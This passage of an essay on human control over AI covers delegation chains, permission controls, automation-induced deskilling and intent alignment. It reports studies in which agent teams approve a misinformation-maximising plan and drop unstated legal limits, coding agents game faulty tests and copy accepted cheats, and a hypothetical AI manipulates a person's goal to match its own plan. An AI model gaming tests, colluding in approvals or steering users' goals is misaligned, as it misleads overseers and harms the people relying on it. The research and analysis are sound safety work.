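Having agents review one another's work did not solve this. Reviewers on the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, an agent approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation, even though the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Changing the organisation's structure also made little difference, across 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents.

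The bank may not have lost control in this experiment. It asked for profit and got a profitable plan, whereas the single agent gave it something it had not asked for. The developer did lose control, because its guidelines stopped governing what its model did, and the borrowers would have lost the most. A client who cares only about profit might reasonably prefer the team, but one who assumed the plan would be legal would find that the agents had dropped this unstated condition somewhere along the chain.

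The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in two tasks, falling from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because the newer model improved the single agent and the team equally. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, but its single agents already scored low on ethics. More recent models may do better, so while the result is good evidence that alignment can fail to carry over from one agent to a team, it is weak evidence about how often that happens now. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) adds a counterexample in which the harm came from using a weaker model as the subagent, not from delegation itself.

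### Cheating that spreads

Agents that share their work can also pick up habits that nobody told them to adopt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

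Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

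Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission and that the cheat itself demonstrates a method. A rejection removes the permission, but later agents can still see the method.

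Warnings worked better, provided they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

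The habit of cheating carried over more readily within one conversation than across a handoff. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The loss of context that weakens good instructions in a handoff can apparently also stop bad habits from being passed on.

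Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would have led someone to expect 7 per cent of agents to cheat, which was far from the actual rate in the team.

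### Authority that cannot grow

The simplest remedy is to let an agent pass on only permissions it has, and preferably not all of them. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that may read a confidential contract, summarise it, and send the result to the user or to internal systems. The orchestrator can give a formatting agent permission to rework the summary and send it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system blocks the request before the formatting agent receives anything.

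*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if each handoff can only remove permissions or add conditions, every grant in a chain of any length lies within the one above it, and so within the original grant. The proof assumes that a checkpoint verifies each grant. The paper cites a technical report in which verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff, so verifying ten handoffs would take about 2.2 milliseconds.

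Narrowing each grant does not limit the total. An agent that may spend $100 could allow five subagents to spend $100 each, for a total of $500, without any of them exceeding the original grant. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore adds ceilings on cumulative damage, irreversible effects, computing cost and the number of further handoffs. The surrounding software tracks these ceilings, and the agents cannot raise them.

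*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the benefit of checking handoffs. If each of eight handoffs has a 2 per cent chance of widening an agent's authority, the chance that the final action falls outside the original authority is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15 per cent. If checks refuse four out of five expansions, that chance falls to 3 per cent. The formula is valid only if the expansions are independent, and they are not if one attacker controls what enters the chain.

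These controls do not stop agents from misreading the goal while staying within their permissions. An agent with permission to email a client can still send the wrong email. In the same model, this is the larger risk at every chain length. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also cautions that narrowing authority at each step is an intuition a few early sources share, not yet a settled consensus.

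### Tests and human checkpoints

Because subagents can misread goals, their work itself needs to be checked. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise keep splitting the task until each part has a test or a proof. Verification takes time and computing power, and may not be worth doing for small, low-risk tasks.

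This proposal is in tension with the experiments. Splitting a task further creates more handoffs and narrower jobs, and narrow jobs were one reason the consultancy teams lost sight of ethics. Each part of the predatory loan plan could have passed its own test, which is why someone must also test the combined work against the original instruction. A flawed test invites cheating, so Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

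A person could check the work along the chain, but people are slow. Suppose the chain has ten links, each of which takes two minutes and preserves the intent with probability 0.95. Suppose also that a person takes 30 minutes to respond to each request for a check, and always notices and fixes whatever has gone wrong.

| Human checks along the chain | Chance the intent survives | Total time |
|---|---|---|
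| None | 60% | 20 minutes |
| One, after the fifth link | 77% | 50 minutes |
| Four, after every second link | 90% | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Nine, after every link but the last | 95% | 4 hours 50 minutes |

The first check takes half an hour and adds 17 percentage points, while the last five take two and a half hours and add 5 points in total. Even those 5 points are optimistic, because people who get too many requests start approving them without looking. If nine requests made her catch only half of the errors, the intent would survive 90 per cent of the time, no better than with four careful checks, which take half as long.

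Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Where agents compete on speed, a firm that waits half an hour for each approval will lose work to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues argue that regulators would have to require some checks.

Another proposal is to add liability firebreaks, points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Accepting liability lets the work continue without a pause, but it protects the person only if a company with enough money backs the agent, and it compensates her for a bad result without giving her any say over it. Stopping to ask lets her decide but delays the work. It makes most sense just before steps that nobody can undo, such as a payment or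 the deletion of a database, and less sense before a step like writing a draft, which agents can redo in minutes.

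## How automation weakens the operator who must take over

An agent that hands a decision back to a person helps only if that person can still make it. People who supervise machines often lose that ability, because the machine does the work that used to keep them in practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that a more advanced automatic control system may depend more on its human operator.

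Bainbridge's paper came out four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute that borrows her title, Strauch recalls that the operators' errors there led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing people from such systems altogether. Bainbridge explained why trying to remove them could make things worse.

### The tasks left over

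Designers who think of operators as slow and unreliable try to automate the operators' work. Bainbridge objected that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She also pointed out that designers who try to eliminate operators still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, and often nobody has thought about how to support them.

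Automation leaves the operator mostly to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Losing the easy parts of a job can make these hard parts harder. An operator who adjusts a temperature by hand all day learns how the plant responds, and she needs that knowledge when a pump fails.

Even a highly motivated person can't keep her attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators don't check a system closely when it has run well for a long time. Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a user can approve an AI agent's actions without reading them.

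Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether the computer is doing its job well. The company installed it because it does the job better than she does, but asks her to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she can't check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, she has no good basis for doing so. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". That is too strong for work whose results are easier to check than to produce, such as a computer-checked proof, but it seems right where checking a decision takes the same judgement as making it.

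### What fades without practice

When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, she makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots and then corrects too far, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills get worse without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore control the plant like a novice. She also can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from misjudging her last adjustment.

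Operators also forget how the plant works, because people recall best what they use often. They learn this mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for an expert's loss of skill and "never-skilling" for a novice's failure to develop it.

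Even a well-practiced operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current behavior. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. The user of a coding agent is in a similar position when the agent stops after hours of work and asks her what to do.

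The timing makes these problems worse, because a takeover usually happens when something has already gone wrong and the operator has to do unusual things under pressure. She needs more skill and a lighter workload than on a normal day, but she is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill, and thought that one of the worst kinds of job is one that is boring and carries responsibility but offers no chance to become good at it. Those operators still had some control over the automation, since they could turn it off and run the plant themselves. Operators who had never learned to run the plant manually would have had to accept whatever the automation did.

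### An example with numbers

Suppose a person who does a task by hand fails 2 per cent of the time, while automation fails 1 per cent of the time. An operator who is in practice recovers 90 per cent of the automation's failures, and one who is out of practice recovers 50 per cent. The final failure rates are

practised operator: 1% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1%

unpractised operator: 1% × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5%

In 10,000 runs, manual work fails 200 times, automation with a practised operator 10 times, and automation with an unpractised operator 50 times. Automation fails less often than manual work in both cases, so a company that compares failures before and after automating will correctly conclude that it was right to automate. It may never notice the 40 failures that a practised operator would have prevented.

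The operator's control over the automation's failures has fallen by much more than the overall results suggest. Out of 100 failures, she used to be able to rescue 90 and can now rescue only 50. If her only choices are to step in or not, and no failure fixes itself, her control drops from 0.76 bits per failure to 0.32. The automation has already failed in these cases, so nobody gains the control she loses, and the result is worse than zero-sum.

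How much this matters depends on how reliable the automation is.

| How often the automation fails | Final failures, practised operator | Final failures, unpractised operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

In the top row, once the operator loses their skill, the automated system fails more often than the manual work it replaced, which failed 2 per cent of the time. In the bottom row, the automation alone does as well as the middle row's automation with a practised operator. As the automation improves, the operator's practice prevents fewer failures, falling from 200 in 10,000 runs in the top row to 40 in the middle row and 4 in the bottom row. Operators also get less practice on the job. At ten runs a day, an operator deals with a failure about every ten days if the automation fails 1 per cent of the time, but about every hundred days if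 it fails 0.1 per cent of the time.

Some failures are harder than others, which the example ignores. Suppose 80 of the 100 failures are easy and 20 are hard, and a practised operator recovers 95 per cent of the easy ones and 70 per cent of the hard ones, for a total of 76 + 14 = 90. If engineers then eliminate the easy failures, she faces only the 20 hard ones and recovers 14. Her recovery rate drops from 90 to 70 per cent, although she is as skilled as ever and fewer failures get through (6 instead of 10). A falling recovery rate therefore doesn't by itself show that an operator has lost skill.

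### Remedies and their own ironies

Bainbridge found that most of the obvious remedies bring back some of the problem. Operators need alarms, and possibly alarms on the alarms, but a wall of flashing red lights confuses them. A screen can show the values the process should have, but operators won't watch it if the computer rarely fails, and a computer that can work out the right values could do the monitoring itself. Operators who have learned to rely on computer displays will also struggle if an emergency disables the displays. One suggestion she thought sensible was to wire the main instruments directly and use the computer for the detail.

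Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank starts to leak, the controller lets in more water, and the level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open, then suddenly drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also thought that if an operator has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is less efficient and loses some of the benefit of automating.

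Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine can shut itself down and nobody has to take over in a hurry. An aircraft in flight can't do that. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

To keep up skills, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The example above gives an idea of what this costs. If the operator does a share m of the runs by hand, and this keeps her recovery rate at 90 per cent, the overall failure rate is

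2% × m + 0.1% × (1 − m)

An operator who does one run in twenty by hand has a rate of about 0.2 per cent, less than half the 0.5 per cent of one who never practises. Her rate stays lower than if she never practised until she does 21 per cent of the runs by hand. Very reliable automation leaves little room for practice on the job, because each run done by hand is then much riskier than an automatic one. If the automation fails only 0.1 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 2 per cent.

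That leaves simulators, which can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. She noted the irony of training operators to follow written procedures and then relying on their intelligence when the procedures don't cover the situation. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. It is hard to persuade a company to make that investment, because each hour of training prevents fewer failures when the system is reliable.

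Another approach keeps the person in charge and has the computer advise her. But someone following advice reacts more slowly than someone carrying out her own plan, and gets no practice in working out what to do. In one study Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with the computer's help because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

Automation can also help in an emergency. Bainbridge cites a simulator study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less thoroughly when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more, because the autopilot freed them to think. The effect on the operator seems to depend partly on whether automation takes over the problem she needs to understand or the routine work that would distract her from it.

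### Experiments on degrees of automation

Most early evidence for Bainbridge's argument came from laboratories. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. More automation went with better performance while it worked and worse performance after it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

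The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance across 16 experiments, and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown across nine. The trade-off was much steeper, with averages of 0.68 and −0.90, in experiments that compared machines that only gather and analyse information with machines that also help choose or carry out an action. However, the −0.90 figure seems to rest on just two experiments.

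These experiments can show that the degree of automation affected performance in the laboratory, because the researchers set it themselves. The averages are a poor guide to the size of the effects, since they record only which conditions differed significantly. Most participants were students who had just learned the task, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. The results are better evidence that people lose track of a process they aren't controlling than that expertise decays over months or years.

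Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for this effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and didn't find it. Operators with more automation handled the failures no worse and scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system is doing. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, while the automation that guided operators through their procedures kept working. This is a strong objection because Bainbridge's problem arises when the automation itself fails. They add that the study had only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings suggested a trade-off. But they don't supply the missing evidence, and they accept that the question remains open for complex real work.

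### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Colonoscopy lets researchers study the question in ordinary medical practice. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on her screen. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

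Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used AI or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

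| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points in unaided detection (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

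The use of dates allows a fair comparison between examinations with and without AI after the system arrived, but the comparison that matters here is between unaided work before and after. Anything else that changed at the same time could explain that drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if part of those centres' earlier lead had been luck.

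The bottom row of the table shows that, even with AI, the endoscopists detected adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing AI-assisted detection with the unaided detection of doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. But detection could also have fallen, with or without AI, because the doctors were busier or saw different patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation among the possible explanations. An expert in clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

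Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is easier to record than adenoma detection but less well tested as a measure of quality.

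| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, so any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter in a hospital whose AI system suddenly broke down.

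The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall in detection from 28 per cent to about 23, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. The AI didn't improve their detection, so they may have paid little attention to it, in which case there would be no reason to expect them to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and on average more than a year passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm from the AI. Several of them also did very few examinations in the final phase.

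Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, report a more encouraging result from a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even when working without AI, while the others showed no clear change. The study was non-randomised and included 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Its results count against the idea that working alongside AI must quickly weaken an expert's skill. They aren't good evidence that AI made the doctors better, because doctors can improve over three years for many reasons.

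### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. A random half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010) and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging, the skill of finding and explaining errors. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

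Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
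| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Because participants were randomly assigned, this study is the best evidence here that AI assistance causes people to learn less, at least in the first hour. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny, so the study doesn't establish that these differences in use explain their scores. Those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have closed after a few weeks of work with Trio.

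More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, since general programming experience did not protect them. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that do the whole task, because users of a chat assistant still have to think about what to ask.

### Whether higher-level skills make up for the loss

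People have long given up old skills for new ones. Most programmers today can't write machine code, yet they can build far more than the programmers who had to. On this view, someone who stops writing code by hand and learns to direct AI agents is working at a higher level of abstraction and has more control than before.

There is some evidence that this is happening. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Forty-five per cent described doing familiar work faster, 37 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12 per cent described new kinds of work, such as building for AI agents and directing them. Many also said they had learned new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and developers who feel able to direct an agent may not be able to tell when it has gone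 wrong. Choudhuri makes the related point that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgement.

The reply succeeds only when the person can make the higher-level judgement, and tell a good result from a bad one, without the lost skill. A passenger can choose a destination and see whether she has arrived without knowing how to drive. But an editor who stops learning Polish because an AI system translates for her can judge only whether the English reads well, not whether it matches the meaning of the Polish. Good English may even mislead her about accuracy, since a fluent mistranslation looks just like a good translation.

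Programming requires both kinds of judgement. Deciding what a program should do takes little knowledge of any particular library, but reviewing an agent's code takes the ability to read and debug it, and the people with an assistant fell furthest behind in debugging. When Claude left empty stubs in the port of Bun, Sumner could recognise a bad workaround because he had written such programs himself. Automatic tests can replace some of that skill, but someone has to judge whether they cover what matters, and Bun's tests did not catch everything.

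The people who direct AI systems well today mostly learned their skills before those systems existed, so their success is little evidence of how well their successors will do. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants run by former manual operators. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the problem is hard to see in current data. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, but they capture how people apply the skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are acquiring new skills, but only on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's finding that experts succeed more often than novices with Claude Code comes from usage records, so it doesn't show where the next experts will come from.

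*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and links them to two international contests that ban AI under supervision. The patterns are consistent with the qualifying rounds for those contests admitting people who use AI to complement their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. Yao didn't assign anyone to either habit, so the strongest programmers may just have been the least tempted to skip practice. But two programmers can produce the same work with an assistant and differ greatly in what they could do without it, so an employer who wants to know which could take over has to test them without the assistant.

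## Whether an intent-aligned AI system's power is human power

Someone who can no longer do a task, or check how an AI system did it, may still get the result she wants if the system is trying to give it to her. She may seem to have lost nothing, because she can in effect do everything the system can do. If so, a more capable system adds to her control as long as it is trying to help, and people can lose control only to systems that aren't.

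*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano used the term "intent-aligned" for such a system in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Because the definition is about motives, an assistant that misunderstands an instruction or overlooks a side effect is still aligned. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

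In Christiano's example, an assistant believes that a person, H, likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. This is the *de dicto* reading of alignment, which he prefers. On the *de re* reading, an AI is aligned if it is trying to bring about the particular thing that H in fact wants. An AI devoted to buying oranges would then be aligned with anyone who likes oranges, even if it didn't care what they like. Christiano says his definition is extremely imprecise, because nobody has a clear account of "trying" for an AI system, and "what H wants" is even more of a problem.

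### The commander's argument

People credit a general with the power of her army. She can take a city she could never take alone because thousands of soldiers follow her orders. If the army doubles in size and still obeys, she can do more, and people would not say that the soldiers had gained power at her expense. An intent-aligned AI system would be like an obedient army, and whatever it could do would count as part of the power of the person directing it.

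Harris and Suo's grid simulations are consistent with this view. With identical rewards, the human's POWER was slightly higher when the AI had the central square than when she had it (0.9206 against 0.9139). The AI's scores were the same as hers. If the AI's power is hers, the total should include it only once, because adding the two scores to get 1.84 would count every reward twice.

Measuring control in bits leads to a similar conclusion. An AI system that only carries out a person's choices controls none of the bits, even if it is more capable than any human.

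One might object that she isn't doing anything herself. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) answers a similar complaint by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had accused the economist Amartya Sen of valuing only what people achieve by their own active effort. Sen's example is an unconscious patient who is known to oppose a certain treatment. The doctors withhold it, although they think this lowers the patient's chances of recovery. The patient makes no choice at the time, but the patient's preference still decides what happens. Pettit concludes that freedom requires a decisive preference, but not always a decisive choice. The same seems true of control, since a minister controls more than the letters she types herself.

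### Power and luck

Getting the outcome one wants is still different from determining it. Peter Morriss and other theorists treat power as a capacity to do things, which a person can lack even when she gets everything she wants. Gilabert likewise holds in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

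The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished luck from power, and *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his terms. Luck is the probability that someone gets what she wants without trying. Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if she tries, so luck plus decisiveness is her probability of success when she tries. The more opposition she could overcome, the more power she has. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that doesn't make it more powerful.

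Suppose an AI system runs the buses in one town, and a resident wants a later last bus. The system has a 90 per cent chance of adding one if she does nothing and a 92 per cent chance if she asks, so her luck is 0.90 and her decisiveness is 0.02. In the next town, a council runs the buses, and a resident with the same wish has a 10 per cent chance of getting it if she does nothing and a 50 per cent chance if she campaigns, so her luck is 0.10 and her decisiveness is 0.40. The second resident has far more say in whether a later bus runs, even though she is far less likely to get one.

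Barry's definition is too broad, however. If the AI added the bus because it worked out that the first resident wanted it, the definition would still count her getting it as luck. Pettit's condition handles this case better, since it treats her preference as in control if she gets what she prefers *because* she prefers it, whether or not she had to ask.

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed Barry's account, measures a person's power by imagining that everyone else's preferences had been different. Her power is the probability that she would get what she wanted by acting, taken over all those possibilities. Whether an AI system's power counts as hers therefore depends on whether the system is part of her equipment or another actor. Equipment such as a lift has no preferences to vary, so what it can do for her counts toward her power. If the AI system is an actor, its preferences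 must be varied too, and most of its power no longer counts as hers. Her power then includes only what she could make the system do even if it wanted something else, for example by threatening to shut it down or by retraining it.

The comparison between an intent-aligned AI system and an army is imperfect because a general doesn't rely on her soldiers wanting to take a city. Many would rather go home, but she can use pay, discipline and military courts to keep them there. Intent alignment makes these means of control unnecessary while it lasts, but doesn't provide them if it fails.

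Luck can also be dependable. Dowding describes capitalists as "systematically lucky", because competition for votes stops any government from moving to a socialist economy, whether or not businesses intervene. Capitalists may be powerful too, but if they are only lucky, they can't respond when someone challenges their interests. Lukes and Haglund object that a steady match between a group's interests and what happens can't plausibly be chance. Businesses constrain politicians just by operating as usual, because governments' chances of re-election depend on it. Business power also varies with political choices, as a comparison with Scandinavia suggests.

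Both sides have a point that applies to AI systems. If the systems served people well for decades, the reason might be that developers knew customers would leave a provider whose system stopped serving them. People would then have power over the systems even if they never had to use it. But if the systems served people only because their training happened to turn out well, and nobody could retrain them, Dowding's description would fit better. People would get what they wanted until the systems' goals changed, and could then do nothing about it.

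### Swapping the goal

We can test whether a result depends on a person's goal by changing the goal and seeing whether the result changes. Suppose she is equally likely to have any of four goals, A, B, C or D, and the AI system can achieve any of them. If G is the goal she starts with and O is the outcome, her control is the mutual information I(G; O), which is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| What the AI system does | Outcome matches the goal she started with | Outcome matches the goal she ends up with | Bits from her original goal to the outcome |
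|---|---|---|---|
| Follows whichever goal she has | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Always pursues A, which she happens to want now | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Changes her goal to suit its own plan | 25% | 100% | 0 |

The percentages are averages over all four goals. When the AI follows her, each goal leads to a different outcome, so anyone who sees the outcome can tell which goal she had. An AI that always pursues A produces A whatever she wanted, so the outcome doesn't show what her goal was.

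Because she currently wants A, the two systems look the same from day to day. Both give her everything she asks for, and she might rate them equally in a survey. They differ in the same way as Christiano's two readings. The AI that always pursues A is aligned with her *de re*, like the assistant devoted to oranges, and will keep pursuing A even if she changes her mind.

Pettit defends the same requirement by arguing that if freedom meant only getting what one prefers, a prisoner could become free by coming to prefer prison. A person's preference is decisive only if she would also have got the alternative had she preferred it. Sen made a related objection to standard consumer theory, which sees no real loss when a consumer loses every option except the one she would have chosen anyway.

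A system that shares someone's values may therefore do worse on this test than one that works for pay. If she changed her goal from A to B, a hired AI would switch with her for as long as she could pay, even if it didn't care about her goals at all, while an AI that valued A for its own sake would not switch.

The AI that changes her goal is the hardest to detect. Suppose it has chosen plan C and persuades her to want C before carrying it out. She ends up content with an outcome that matches her wish. If the system's plans varied at random among the four, a tester who recorded many such cases would find 2 bits of mutual information between her final wish and the outcome, just as with the AI that follows her. But the system would have caused both. Mutual information is the same in either direction, so measuring it can't show who influenced whom. A tester therefore has to set the person's goal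 before the system can affect it.

Harris and Suo's result has this ambiguity, because the human's POWER would have been the same whether the AI had adopted her goals or she had adopted the AI's. The result supports the commander's argument only if we also assume that the goals match because the AI's follow hers.

Intent alignment doesn't guarantee 2 bits either. If an AI tries to follow her goal but misreads it one time in ten, and then picks one of the other three at random, her control is

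2 − h(0.1) − 0.1 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.37 bits

where h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 is the uncertainty about whether it has misread her. In the extreme case, a sincere assistant that assumes everybody likes apples buys apples for everyone. It is aligned by Christiano's definition, yet her preferences make no difference to what it buys.

Christiano adds that an aligned AI would try to clarify what the person wants. It would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the answer matters to her, how sure it is, and how annoying the question would be. An aligned system should therefore move closer to 2 bits as it gets better at judging when it might be wrong. This is probably the best argument that a capable, intent-aligned system's power is the power of the person it serves. The argument depends on the system following her goal when that goal changes. Heitzig and Potham measure human power across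 many possible goals for the same reason.

### Open doors and doorkeepers

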